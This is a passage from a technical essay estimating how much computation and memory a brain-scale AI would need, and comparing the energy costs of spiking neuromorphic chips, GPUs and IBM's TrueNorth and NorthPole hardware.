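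Byrnes later gave the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 game console whose processor ran at about 3 megahertz. Reproducing its behaviour perfectly at full speed required a 3-gigahertz PC. Less accurate emulators had run the same games in the 1990s on 25-megahertz PCs, with a clock speed about 120 times lower, though they needed patches for some games and got a few pixels wrong.

Carlsmith makes a similar point with a GPU. The Nvidia V100 has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that ticks about 10⁹ times a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might assume one operation per transistor per tick, or 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. The chip actually performs about 10¹⁴, so the estimate would be about 200,000 times too high.

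These examples show that the saving can be enormous, but we can't infer from them how large it is for a brain. Neurons may resemble transistors, with the algorithm several levels above them. Or they may resemble the units of an artificial neural network, where multiplying inputs by weights is the algorithm and counting the weights gives roughly the right estimate. One study found that activity in local networks of thousands of neurons varied along only about ten dimensions, which suggests that many neurons represent the same few quantities. Some of that redundancy may exist to average out noise, which digital chips don't have. Byrnes guesses that the saving is a factor of 100, but says he is stating the number without justification.

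He doesn't reduce his figure of 10¹⁴ by this factor, so the factor serves as a safety margin. If a faithful simulation took 100 operations per event, a hundredfold reduction would bring the total back to 10¹⁴.

The margin would be far too small if neurons compute much more than the simple models assume. David Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial networks in 2020 to predict the output of a detailed model of one cortical neuron, and needed seven layers to do it accurately. By Carlsmith's calculation, that network takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second, or 2 × 10²¹ for a whole brain. He treats the result as interesting but weak evidence. Beniaguev and colleagues say that a smaller network might do as well, and a system that is hard to predict doesn't necessarily compute anything useful. (Predicting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, but nobody can use the hurricane as one.)

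The saving also disappears if nobody works out the brain's algorithm. Byrnes's biggest worry about his own estimate is that researchers will miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and compensate with brute force. Simulating neurons in detail won't necessarily reveal that principle. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) describes the Blue Brain Project's model of 4.2 million rat neurons and 14.2 billion synapses, whose activity resembles recordings from living animals in several respects. Quite different settings of the neurons and synapses could produce similar activity, so the match doesn't confirm that the model has the right mechanisms. A team that couldn't identify those mechanisms would have to keep simulating details that might not matter.

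### How much a brain stores

Carlsmith's estimate assumes that the computer has all the memory it needs. Estimates of how much it needs vary even more than estimates of computation, from about 10 gigabytes to 2 petabytes, a factor of 200,000.

The low figure comes from Byrnes, who guessed that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would compress to about 100 GB and still hold 100 times as much knowledge of words and facts as a person does. That implies about 1 GB for the person. If such knowledge fills a tenth of the cortex, the whole cortex holds about 10 GB. As a check, he calculated that learning 100 bits per second for 25 years also comes to about 10 GB.

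In 2024 Byrnes weakened the claim to under 100 GB after a reader brought up memory savants. Kim Peek reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes estimated that their text would compress to about 3 GB, but Peek also remembered phone books, which are harder to compress. An RTX 4090 has only 24 GB of memory, so 100 GB wouldn't fit on one, but Byrnes kept his headline odds for a gaming PC.

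Even 100 GB is less than 0.01 bits per synapse for a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses. Byrnes attributes this to synapses doing calculations as well as storing information, so a fact used in 1,000 calculations may need 1,000 synapses. For example, the visual cortex probably learns to detect edges separately for each small patch of the visual field, whereas many image-recognition programs store one edge detector and apply it everywhere.

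Jacob Cannell, an AI researcher who criticised a draft of the post, drew a different conclusion from the same mismatch. He agrees that the brain's knowledge would probably compress well, but argues that computationally efficient circuits are never compact, so a machine needs enough memory for the full circuit.

A program can use more memory to do less computation, or the reverse. Suppose it has to find straight-line distances between 1,000 towns on a flat map. It can store two coordinates per town, or 2,000 numbers, and calculate each distance with two subtractions, two multiplications, an addition and a square root. Or it can store all 499,500 distances in a table and look them up. The table takes about 250 times the memory and avoids the arithmetic, though it contains no more information than the coordinates. According to Carlsmith, the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich faced this choice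 in a brain simulation. Storing the synaptic weights would have taken 10,000 terabytes (TB), which he didn't have, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

Byrnes replied that if the brain uses extra memory to reduce computation, it should compute less than a compact language model, but he thinks it computes more. He estimates that the language-related tenth of the cortex performs 3 × 10¹² operations in the 0.3 seconds that a thought might take. GPT-3 needed about a tenth of that to process one token and learn from it. Cannell estimated that the brain and GPT-3 needed roughly equal computation, but he pointed out that the brain learns language from perhaps 100 times less text. So the extra synapses may make learning faster, even if they don't reduce the computation needed for thinking.

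This makes Cannell's objection stronger than the comparison of operations suggests. Byrnes expects a real AGI to keep learning while it works, and he came to accept that learning needs more storage than the finished knowledge does, perhaps because the brain keeps track of many hypotheses that turn out to be wrong. He thinks fewer than 1% of synaptic events serve this purpose, and that a compressed store could handle the rest. Nobody has built such a system, and Byrnes says one way he could be wrong is if an AGI needs 10 to 100 TB.

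Storing the weights of 10¹⁴ synapses takes 100 TB at one byte per weight. If the wiring is irregular, the machine also has to record where each synapse leads, which takes 37 bits per synapse to identify one of 100 billion neurons. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* allows about 100 bits per synapse for the wiring, weight, type and position, or roughly 2 petabytes for a particular person's brain. For simulations of mammal brains, *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* names memory capacity and the connections between chips as the main hardware limits, ahead of processing power.

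### Low, middle and high cases

Computation and memory can vary independently. Cannell accepts the low case for computation, about 10¹⁴ events per second, but wants the middle case for memory, with all 10¹⁴ synapses stored. Even the low case is cautious, and an efficient algorithm might need less. The high case leaves out the 2 × 10²¹ operations that Beniaguev and colleagues' network implies.

| Case | Assumption about computation | Operations per second | Assumption about memory | Bytes stored |
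|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | One operation for each of 10¹⁴ events | 10¹⁴ | Compressed knowledge only | 10¹¹ (100 GB) |
| Middle | Carlsmith's central estimate | 10¹⁵ | One byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses | 10¹⁴ (100 TB) |
| High | 100 operations for each of 10¹⁵ events | 10¹⁷ | Weights and full wiring of one person's brain | 2 × 10¹⁵ (2 petabytes) |

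## The energy of a spike against the energy of a multiplication

At 10¹⁴ operations per second, the low case for a brain-scale system, every picojoule (pJ, a trillionth of a joule) per operation adds 100 watts to power consumption. The brain uses about 20 watts. If it handles 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second, that is about 0.2 pJ per event, including the energy for everything else its cells do.

The usual argument for spikes is about the price of arithmetic. As Zhou and colleagues put it in introducing their spiking language models, spikes replace high-power multiply-accumulates with low-power additions. The much-copied prices come from a 2014 talk by the chip designer Mark Horowitz. On chips with 45-nanometre circuits, adding two 32-bit floating-point numbers takes 0.9 pJ and multiplying them takes 3.7 pJ, so a multiply-accumulate takes 4.6 pJ. Silent units send nothing, so they cost nothing.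 That gives the standard formula:

spiking energy = connections × spike rate × T × 0.9 pJ

ordinary energy = connections × 4.6 pJ

If a spiking network runs for four time steps and 10% of its units spike in each, the average connection carries 0.4 spikes and uses 0.36 pJ. That is about a thirteenth of the 4.6 pJ that a connection uses in an ordinary network. By this formula, a spiking network saves energy as long as the average connection carries fewer than about five spikes over the run.

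A 2026 paper, *BiSpikCLM* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues), still reports savings of that size. It puts the energy use of its 1.3-billion-parameter spiking language model at 10.6% of that of the ordinary OPT-1.3B with four time steps, and 5.88% with two. The spiking model scores 42.19% and 41.33% respectively on reasoning tests, compared with 49.73% for OPT. The standard formula would give the same two energy percentages at spike rates of about 14% and 15%.

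### The wrong rival and the missing costs

The figure of 4.6 pJ is for a network that multiplies 32-bit numbers, and few engineers who care about energy would run one. By the equivalence theorem, four rounds of spikes carry no more information than a 3-bit integer, so a fair comparison is with a network that has 3-bit activations (the values that units send each other). In Horowitz's figures, an 8-bit integer multiplication takes 0.2 pJ and an 8-bit addition 0.03 pJ. At those figures, a whole multiply-accumulate in the 3-bit network would use 0.23 pJ, about a quarter of the energy that the formula assigns to an addition in the spiking network.

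A spiking chip can also use 8-bit additions, and then the ratio is back to nearly eight to one. But both amounts are now so small that the result depends on energy uses the formula omits. Before a unit can add a weight, the chip has to read that weight from memory. The spike has to travel from one core to another, usually with an address attached. Unlike an ordinary unit, a spiking unit also has to keep its voltage V from step to step, which means reading it, changing it and writing it back.

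### The cost of moving a bit

Yan and colleagues put the first two of these costs into a model that compares a spiking network with its low-precision twin, which has the same connections and the same weights. They assume a chip made of many small cores, with the weights stored in each core. Activations can travel in two ways. The chip can send an addressed message for each one that isn't zero, or it can send all of them, zeros included, in a fixed order that makes addresses unnecessary. For one connection over the whole time window, the four possibilities are

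spiking, messages: T·s·(M + W + A)

spiking, stream: T·(m + W) + T·s·A

ordinary, messages: d·(b·M + W + C)

ordinary, stream: b·m + W + d·C

Here s is the spike rate, d is the share of the ordinary network's activations that aren't zero, and b is the number of bits in each activation. M is the energy to send one bit in a message, and m is the energy to send it in a stream. W is the energy to read a weight, A to do an addition, and C to do a multiply-accumulate. Each network uses whichever of its two methods takes less energy.

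Yan and colleagues take M as 3 pJ, an average for Intel's first Loihi chip that includes the address and other routing information. They measured m at 0.25 pJ on a 22-nanometre circuit. Both figures are for sending data between neighbouring cores. An addition on the same 22-nanometre process takes 0.054 pJ, so sending one spike to a neighbouring core takes about as much energy as 55 additions. Their published break-even points imply that W is about 0.3 pJ for an 8-bit weight and that C is roughly 0.1 to 0.15 pJ for a 3-bit activation.

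The network from the start of this section, with four steps and a 10% spike rate, looks quite different at these prices. Suppose 80% of its rival's activations are zero, a reasonable share for a network of rectifier units. Here are the picojoules per connection, with 8-bit weights:

| Network and method | Activations | Weight reads | Arithmetic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking, messages | 1.2 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 1.34 |
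| Spiking, stream | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.02 | 2.22 |
| Ordinary, messages | 1.8 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 1.89 |
| Ordinary, stream | 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 1.08 |

The spiking network does best with messages and the ordinary network does best with a stream. When each uses its better option, the spiking network uses about 24% more energy. The standard formula gives the spiking network a 13-fold advantage, but it counts only arithmetic, which makes up less than 3% of either network's total energy.

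The spiking stream compares poorly on energy mainly because the chip rereads each weight in every step. If it held the weight for all four steps, the total would fall to about 1.32 pJ, which is still too high.

One of the assumptions favors the spiking network, because it has each of the 3 bits in the ordinary network's messages use the full 3 pJ, though all three could share one address. If they shared an address and the two extra bits used only as much energy as streamed bits, that row's total would drop from 1.89 to about 0.8 pJ, and the spiking network's disadvantage would grow.

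A more important assumption is that each message serves only one receiving unit, so the formulas count the energy of a whole message for every connection. On a real chip, a message usually serves many units in the core where it arrives. If 100 units share each message, the spiking network needs about 0.15 pJ per connection, and the ordinary network needs about 0.11 pJ if it also sends messages and skips zeros. If the ordinary network had to read every weight even when the input was zero, it would need about 0.34 pJ, more than twice as much as the spiking network. So the comparison depends on whether the clocked chip can skip zeros as well as the spiking chip can.

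### Break-even rates

At Yan and colleagues' prices, with each receiving unit on its own and 80% zeros in the rival, the spiking network uses less energy only below these spike rates:

| Time steps (T) | Bits in the rival's activations | Bits in each weight | Break-even spike rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 29.7% |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 12.3% |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 8.2% |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 5.7% |
| 7 | 3 | 8 | 4.6% |
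| 8 | 4 | 8 | 4.9% |

The break-even rate falls because every extra step requires another round of spikes, while the non-spiking network needs an extra bit only when the number of levels exceeds what its existing bits can represent. The rate rises slightly from seven steps to eight because nine levels no longer fit in 3 bits. More precise weights help the spiking network a little, since they increase the energy of multiplications faster than that of additions. With two steps, the break-even rate is 10.5% for 4-bit weights and 12.3% for 8-bit weights.

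The 29.7% in the first row favors spiking less than it appears to. With one time step, both networks send one bit per input and read the same weights, so their traffic is identical and they differ only in arithmetic. A spiking network with a single time step and no memory of earlier inputs is also equivalent to an ordinary network with 1-bit activations.

These thresholds depend on the energy assumed for each operation. When Yan and colleagues raised and lowered each energy figure by half, the 5.7% threshold ranged from 3.4% to 10.8% for data movement, but only from 5.4% to 6.1% for weight reads. For additions and multiplications, it moved by at most 0.05 percentage points. More efficient wiring between cores would therefore strengthen the energy argument for spiking hardware far more than more efficient additions, which would barely change the threshold.

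Yan and colleagues also varied the energy of a bit sent in a message relative to a bit sent in a stream. They tested VGG16, an image-recognition network, with three to eight time steps on two sets of small photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), which made 12 cases. When the two kinds of bit took equal energy, the spiking network used less energy than its non-spiking counterpart in all 12 cases, needing 59% to 87% as much. It used less in 11 cases when a message bit took four times as much energy as a stream bit, in only one at their normal ratio of 12, and in none at 64. Several recent spiking chip designs do reduce the energy of messages. A comparison that uses a 2018 chip's communication network for the spiking side and a recent laboratory measurement for the other probably overstates the relative energy use of spiking slightly.

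On CIFAR-10 alone, with the normal energy figures, the ratio of spiking to ordinary energy ranged from 0.99, with three steps, to 2.24. The only case in which spiking used less energy therefore saved about 1%, even though VGG16's spike rate was 5.5%, well below the 8.2% in the table. The table is only a rough guide to whole networks, which have their own routing distances, weight reuse and share of zeros. For ResNet-18, another image network, the ratio was 1.07 on CIFAR-10 and 1.02 on CIFAR-100. On the much larger ImageNet collection, the spiking version of RepVGG had a spike rate of 12.4% and used 2.23 times as much energy as the ordinary version.

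The ordinary network can also run without multipliers. A bit-serial chip processes an activation one bit at a time. For each 1, it shifts the weight to match the bit's place and adds it, and it skips each 0. Multiplying a weight by 5, which is 101 in binary, takes two additions, while a rate code would send five spikes and need five additions. In the VGG16 networks, nonzero activations contained only 1.1 to 1.3 ones on average. Compared with the ordinary network on a bit-serial chip, the spiking network was 0.2% better on CIFAR-10 with three time steps, 4% worse with four, and at least 28% worse in the other ten cases.

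Spiking networks compare better on energy when the code uses fewer spikes. Yan and colleagues replaced the rate code with the first-spike code, which needs only one spike per active unit. With everything else unchanged, the spiking network used less energy in five of six cases on CIFAR-10, with a best ratio of 0.66, and in two of six on CIFAR-100. This calculation starts from recorded activations, so it doesn't show whether a network could use the code without losing accuracy. *STEP* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on that. It introduces a common test platform for spiking versions of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, here applied to images. When three of these models received CIFAR-10 images in a first-spike code over four steps, accuracy dropped from about 95% to between 82% and 84%. The models had been designed for input that repeats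 the whole image at every step, so a design suited to the first-spike code might lose less.

Language models are the worst case for spiking in Yan and colleagues' results. Their spike rates are above 30%, so for both networks, streaming activations takes less energy than sending them as messages. The chip also uses each weight for many words at once, so reading the weights takes negligible energy, and the comparison depends mainly on how many bits each network sends. With 15 time steps, the spiking network sends 15 one-bit slots per activation and its non-spiking twin sends 4 bits, a ratio of 3.75. The calculated energy ratio was 3.76 on a test of judging the tone of film reviews, and 3.79 for a spiking version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. With three steps it was 1.5 on all seven language tests. The two networks used equal energy only with a single step, and accuracy on the film reviews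 then fell from about 90% to 67%.

### The cost of remembering the voltage

The third omitted use of energy, updating V, is tiny in the formulas that Yan and colleagues give for a single unit. They count one comparison per step and one subtraction per spike, which is negligible next to the energy of handling 4,096 inputs. Shen and colleagues assume that V is a 32-bit number in a 16-megabyte memory, where accessing each bit takes 3.12 pJ, or about 100 pJ per unit per step.

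They compared three versions of a transformer with about 30 million weights:

| Version | Arithmetic (mJ) | Memory for activations or V (mJ) | Total (mJ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 32-bit | 41.77 | 1.39 | 43.16 |
| Ordinary, low precision | 16.34 | 0.17 | 16.51 |
| Spiking | 11.57 | 5.59 | 17.16 |

The spiking network uses 60% less energy than the 32-bit network. It uses 4% more than the low-precision network, because the extra energy it needs for memory outweighs the reduction in arithmetic. The model has about 14 million unit outputs. The low-precision network stores 4 bits for each output once, while the spiking network handles 32 bits for each in all four steps, which is 32 times as much data.

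The result depends on that assumption. If 8 bits were enough for V, the spiking network's memory energy would fall to 1.4 mJ and its total to about 13 mJ, a fifth less than the total for the network it is compared with. Shen and colleagues also leave out the energy used to read weights and move data between cores, which dominates Yan and colleagues' model. Both models are therefore incomplete, and their results are similar for different reasons.

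Simulations of entire chips account for more of this energy use. *Are SNNs Truly Energy-efficient?* (Bhattacharjee, Yin and colleagues, 2023) tested spiking networks trained with six published methods on two simulators. SATA models a clocked digital grid of arithmetic circuits, and SpikeSim models analogue arrays that store the weights as electrical resistances. By the standard formula, the six methods reduced energy use 10- to 83-fold relative to their respective baselines. The reductions shrank to between 1.3- and 6.8-fold on SATA and between 2- and 25-fold on SpikeSim. They shrank unevenly, so the formula can't reliably rank the methods. On SATA, one network's estimated 15-fold reduction fell to 1.3-fold, while another's estimated 10-fold reduction fell to 4.5-fold.

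On SATA, silent inputs save energy only inside the arithmetic circuits. The chip still fetches the zeros and their weights from its buffers. The circuits that store V and compare it with the threshold can also take up to 62% of the computing units' power. Both problems have partial remedies. Holding the weights in place through all four time steps cut the energy for data movement by 62.5% in one network, and stopping another network once its confidence was high enough cut total energy by 46.5%. Four units can also share one threshold circuit. Ordinary accelerators routinely hold weights in place, however, and ordinary networks already finish in one pass.

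SpikeSim's larger savings come with small errors in the analogue currents. These errors add up over the time steps, and networks lose accuracy unless engineers compensate for them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues reduced the loss to 1.2 percentage points for one network by readjusting some of its settings to the noisy hardware.

### Neurons that hardly ever fire

Defenders of spiking hardware can reply that all these networks are far too active. Cortical neurons fire about once a second or less. With one-millisecond time steps, one spike per second is a spike rate of 0.1%, far below any rate in the break-even table.

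But those break-even rates apply to windows of at most eight steps, and a brain-like network with millisecond steps would need a longer one. The useful measure is the average number of spikes an input sends during the window, which is T times the spike rate. For 100 steps at one spike per second, it is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. The matching ordinary network needs 7 bits to represent the 101 possible counts. With Yan and colleagues' energy figures, the break-even rate for a window this long is about 0.6%, six times the cortical rate, so the reply is correct if we count only the energy of spikes.

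The unit also has to update V in each of the 100 steps. With 1,000 inputs that each fire once a second, a spike arrives every millisecond on average, so a chip that waits for a spike before updating V could skip only about 37% of the steps. Suppose V is a 16-bit number in a small memory beside the arithmetic circuits, where reading or writing a bit takes as much energy as it does for a weight. Each update then takes about 1.2 pJ. The table gives rough totals in picojoules for one unit with 1,000 inputs over the 100-step window.

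| | Each message serves one unit | Each message serves 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| Spiking: spikes, weights and additions | 340 | 40 |
| Spiking: updates of V in every step | 120 | 120 |
| Spiking: total | 460 | 160 |
| Ordinary, 7-bit, reading every weight | 2,100 | 350 |
| Ordinary, 7-bit, skipping zeros | 2,200 | 80 |

When each message serves one unit, the spiking network uses less than a quarter of the energy of a clocked chip. When units share messages, it still uses less than a clocked chip that reads every weight, but more than one that skips zeros, because updating V now takes the largest share of its energy. With 10,000 inputs per unit, at the top of the brain's range, the updates would matter ten times less and the spiking network would again use the least energy. With V in the large memory that Shen and colleagues assume, the updates would take 10,000 pJ and the spiking network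 would use more energy than the clocked chips in every case. For a whole brain, updating 100 billion units a thousand times a second takes 120 watts even at 1.2 pJ each, which is six times the brain's total power and doesn't include sending any spikes. An analogue circuit, in which V leaks away by itself, avoids most of the energy used for updates.

The 7-bit alternative is also more elaborate than necessary. At an average of 0.1 spikes per window, about 90% of the inputs send no spikes, and if the spikes come at random, 95% of the others send exactly one. A clocked chip could send a one-bit message for each active input. It would use about as much energy as the spiking network uses on its spikes, and it would not need to update V.

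Timing could still justify the spike. If it matters in which of the 100 steps the spike arrives, each message carries almost 7 bits, which the clocked chip has to send explicitly. If each of its messages includes one address and the extra bits take as much energy as streamed bits, the clocked chip uses 4.5 pJ per message, compared with 3 pJ for the spike. The spike therefore saves a third of the energy per message, far less than a tenfold reduction.

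The low firing rate is a property of the cortex, and a network doesn't acquire it by running on a spiking chip. A cortical neuron would send 0.1 spikes in a tenth of a second. Yan and colleagues' three-step VGG16 comes close, at 0.16 spikes per input, but it only ties with its 2-bit counterpart. Their language models send about one spike per input with three steps and 4.6 with 15 steps, the latter being 46 times the cortical figure.

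## Where the network is stored and what it costs to read it

Yan and colleagues assume in their energy model that every core keeps its own weights, so reading an 8-bit weight takes only about 0.3 pJ. Few large AI systems work that way. Most digital accelerators keep their weights on separate memory chips, and fetching a weight from there can take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as multiplying by it.

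### Cheap storage and slow reads

Memory and processors are on separate chips because buying them separately is the cheapest way to get a lot of memory and a lot of arithmetic. The memory on a processor, SRAM (static random-access memory), usually takes six transistors per bit. DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) takes one transistor and a capacitor, so it packs far more bits into the same area, but factories make it with a different process, on separate chips. The drawback is that every weight has to travel between chips over a limited number of wires.

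*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) puts a 64-bit read from ordinary DRAM at 1,300 to 2,600 pJ, or about 160 to 325 pJ per byte. Data-centre GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM chips placed next to the processor. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) lists one current stack as delivering 1,638 gigabytes a second at 40 watts, or 24 pJ per byte. An 8-bit multiply-accumulate takes about 0.23 pJ in Horowitz's figures. These numbers come from different generations of chips, so only the rough size of the gaps between them is meaningful.

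| Where the weight is | Energy to read 8 bits | Power for 10¹⁴ reads a second |
|---|---|---|
| SRAM in the same core | 0.3 pJ | 30 W |
| HBM | 24 pJ | 2,400 W |
| Ordinary DRAM | 160–325 pJ | 16,000–33,000 W |

Reading also takes time. The RTX 4090, the gaming GPU in Byrnes's estimate, can perform 8.3 × 10¹³ operations a second but read only 10¹² bytes from memory. If it uses each one-byte weight it reads for a single multiply-accumulate (two operations), its arithmetic circuits run at 2.4% of capacity. Ma and Patterson, who work at Google, report that 64-bit arithmetic on NVIDIA's GPUs became 80 times faster from 2012 to 2022, while memory bandwidth (the bytes a chip can read each second) grew only 17-fold.

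Language models hit this limit whenever they generate text. A model can process all the tokens of a prompt together and use each weight many times per read. But it produces its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For a single user, the chip therefore reads all the weights it needs for every token and uses each of them once per read.

### Cannell's hundred cards

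Jacob Cannell applied this to a brain-sized model in the comments under *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. He accepted Byrnes's figure of 10¹⁴ synaptic events a second, but pointed out that each event requires reading a weight. At one byte per weight, the machine has to read 10¹⁴ bytes a second, and an RTX 4090 can read 10¹². Cannell concluded that one brain-sized model would need about 100 of these cards, however fast their arithmetic is. He expects neuromorphic computing to remove the bottleneck, but he uses the term for any hardware whose memory bandwidth keeps up with its arithmetic, whether or not it uses spikes.

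Byrnes replied that a card that reads 10¹² bytes a second is fast enough. If an adult brain stores only 10 GB of information, as he first estimated, the card could read all of it 100 times a second. He also doubts that a brain consults everything it knows for each thought. In his example, Bob looks at a painting and sees nothing familiar in it until Alice mentions a silly drawing she made of him in 8th grade. If Bob's brain compared the painting with every memory several times a second, he wouldn't have needed the hint. Byrnes infers that most of what a brain stores is "dormant" at any given time.

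Cannell again answered that efficient circuits are never compact. For example, some neural networks store a three-dimensional scene very compactly in their weights, but looking up a single point uses every weight.

This somewhat weakens Byrnes's reply, because each of his two points makes the other less likely. A very compact store probably has to be read in full at each step, and a store that is mostly dormant is probably large. Either might still be fast enough. An RTX 4090 could run a compact 10 GB model at 100 steps a second, which is plenty for a language model producing one token per step. At 100 GB, Byrnes's later and more cautious figure, the card's bandwidth would allow only ten steps a second, and the model wouldn't fit in its memory. But NVIDIA lists 288 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes (TB) a second for its current Rubin GPU, which is enough to hold a 100 GB model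 and read it 192 times a second.

Some existing language models also use only part of their stored knowledge at a time. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many blocks of weights, called experts. For example, Mixtral has 46.7 billion parameters but uses 12.9 billion for each token, according to Patel and Singh. That reduction is much smaller than the one Byrnes has in mind, but it is in the direction he expects.

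Byrnes's estimate has less margin when learning is included. He allows that at most 1% of the 10¹⁴ synaptic events a second involve the extra storage that learning needs. At that limit, reading one byte for each of the 10¹² events would use the RTX 4090's entire bandwidth, leaving none for writing changes back. In his 2024 update, Byrnes listed among his doubts that "maybe memory bandwidth is a huge constraint after all", but he kept his odds the same because he expects researchers to find ways around it.

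Both sides of this exchange understate the simpler problem of memory capacity. Cannell's 100 cards have 2.4 TB of memory in total, but his 10¹⁴ synapses need 100 TB at one byte each. Storing them would take about 4,200 cards, which together could read 42 times as many bytes a second as his argument requires. (Cannell has argued elsewhere that training an AGI would take about 1,000 GPUs because of memory.) The AI-chip engineer who commented on the same post thought that two or three servers with 16 data-centre cards each could handle the arithmetic, but that storing 68 TB of weights would take 960 cards.

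### Sharing each read among many copies

Data centres deal with slow reads mainly by batching. If 100 copies of a model have the same weights, the chip can read a weight once and use it for all 100 before it reads the next.

A Rubin GPU can read a 100 GB model 192 times a second. If the model has one byte per weight and uses every weight in every step, a single copy performs 3.8 × 10¹³ operations a second, about 0.2% of the 1.75 × 10¹⁶ that NVIDIA lists for 8-bit numbers. If 100 copies share each read, each still runs 192 steps a second, but the GPU uses 22% of its arithmetic capacity. The energy for reading a weight falls from 24 pJ to 0.24 pJ per use, about the same as for the multiply-accumulate itself. A large company running thousands of identical AIs can therefore remove most of the memory bottleneck without changing the hardware.

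Batching lets many conversations share each read of a language model's weights, but each conversation has its own key-value cache that must be read separately. The cache stores intermediate results for all the earlier tokens in the conversation, and the chips read it again for every new token. By Patel and Singh's calculation, Meta's Llama 3 8B has 16 GB of weights, and one conversation of 128,000 tokens adds a cache of 17.2 GB. To generate one token for each of 100 such conversations, the chips would read 16 GB of shared weights and 1,720 GB of caches.

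Batching also works badly for networks in which few units spike at once. Suppose that 1% of the units spike in each step and that a chip reads only the weights of those units. If 100 copies of the network are processing different inputs, different units spike in each copy, and a given unit has a 63% chance of spiking in at least one of them. The chip therefore reads about 63% of the weights in each step and uses each of those only about 1.6 times on average. It would have to run 10,000 copies to use each weight 100 times per read, which a network with every unit active achieves with 100 copies. Mixture-of-experts models have a milder form of the same problem, because different conversations use different experts.

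A robot that carries its own AI runs one copy for one user, so it can't spread each read of the weights across many users. AIs that keep learning and end up with different weights can't share reads either. A hundred copies of a 100 GB model would then need 10 TB of memory, and the chips would have to read all of it at each step. Engineers could reduce this by storing one common set of weights and a short list of changes for each copy. If each copy changed 1% of its weights, the chips would read roughly 200 GB per step, not counting the positions of the changes. But nobody knows whether an AI that learns the way people do would change so few of them.

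A brain is always in this position, because it has its own weights and runs a single copy. Keeping the weights next to the circuits that do the arithmetic is therefore an advantage for the kind of machine Garcia has in mind, a robot with human-level intelligence on board. IBM spent more than a decade finding out whether that advantage depends on spikes.

### From TrueNorth to NorthPole

The TrueNorth chip had a million spiking neurons and 256 million low-precision synapses (Modha, 2019, *IEEE Computer Cover Feature — TrueNorth*). It followed the brain closely by giving each synapse its own place in memory, next to its neuron. It used very little power but needed a lot of silicon for a small network.

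Modha's team took a different approach with TrueNorth's successor, NorthPole. In an October 2023 IEEE Spectrum article republished by StatNano (2023), Modha said the aim was "to dramatically reduce the potential capital cost of TrueNorth". He told Defense One (2023) that the team had tried to optimise energy, time and "every capital cost of a transistor".

The NorthPole team explained in its 2023 Science paper, quoted in Neural Loop's *NorthPole, IBM's Latest Neuromorphic AI Hardware*, that the brain's chemistry suits many slow neurons, each with a fixed set of synapses, while silicon suits fewer, faster ones. TrueNorth's network advances 1,000 steps a second, whereas NorthPole's clock can run at up to 425 million cycles a second, so NorthPole can reuse the same arithmetic circuits for one part of a network after another. Giving every neuron its own circuits would be wasteful because those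 circuits would spend time waiting.

NorthPole also stores each weight only once. Its 256 cores each have their own memory, and wires on the chip carry weights to whichever cores need them next. In some cases this makes each core's memory effectively 256 times larger. At least within one chip, then, processors can share one copy of an edge detector for the whole visual field, although the engineer who commented on Byrnes's post had argued that each processor running it needs its own. With four times as many transistors as TrueNorth, NorthPole can hold networks 640 times larger and do 3,000 times as much computation.

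Little of the neuroscience was left by the time IBM built NorthPole. The Next Platform pointed out that the chip's cores appear to do plain vector and matrix arithmetic, and called IBM's claim that TrueNorth had inspired it "a bit of a stretch". Modha later wrote in *PNAS* (2025) that the team was "driven not so much by neuroscience" as by the architecture's mathematical potential.

On ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, NorthPole was 22 times as fast as NVIDIA's V100, a GPU from a similar generation of manufacturing, and processed 25 times as many images per joule. It processed five times as many per joule as the much newer H100. IBM reported that NorthPole ran about 4,000 times as fast as TrueNorth. In the talk *Neural Inference at the Frontier of Energy, Space, and Time*, Akopyan (2024), who leads IBM's chip design team, says NorthPole has a lower capital cost because it needs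 fewer transistors for a given throughput.

These results can't be due entirely to the location of the memory. NorthPole also saves circuitry by using numbers of 8 bits or fewer and by not supporting training or general programs. ResNet-50 has only about 25 million weights, so it fits easily on one chip. But the results show that a clocked chip without spikes can benefit from keeping memory next to computation, as the brain does.

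Language models are a harder test because they are much larger. In September 2024, IBM ran a 3-billion-parameter model on 16 NorthPole cards. The cards produced 28,356 tokens a second, and each user waited less than a millisecond between tokens. According to *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole* (Modha, 2024), they produced 72.7 times as many tokens per joule as an H100 running at the lowest delay that any of the GPUs reached. The most energy-efficient GPU, an L4, had 46.9 times NorthPole's delay. These comparisons use different GPUs, one chosen for low delay and the other for efficiency. A GPU responds fastest to each user when it serves few users at once, but it is most efficient when it batches many. NorthPole has much less of this trade-off because its weights are stored next to its arithmetic circuits.

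### The rack that holds three small models

The drawback appears when the model grows. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes a full rack of 288 NorthPole cards that IBM built in 2025. The paper estimates the rack's power use at 30 kilowatts, based on a measurement of 10 kilowatts for a third of the load. Together, the cards can read 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bytes a second from their own memory.

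Each chip has 192 MB for weights and intermediate results, so even small models need many chips:

| Model | Parameters | NorthPole cards |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.1 | 3 billion | 16 |
| Granite 3.3 | 8 billion | 84 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20 billion | 104 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | 440 |

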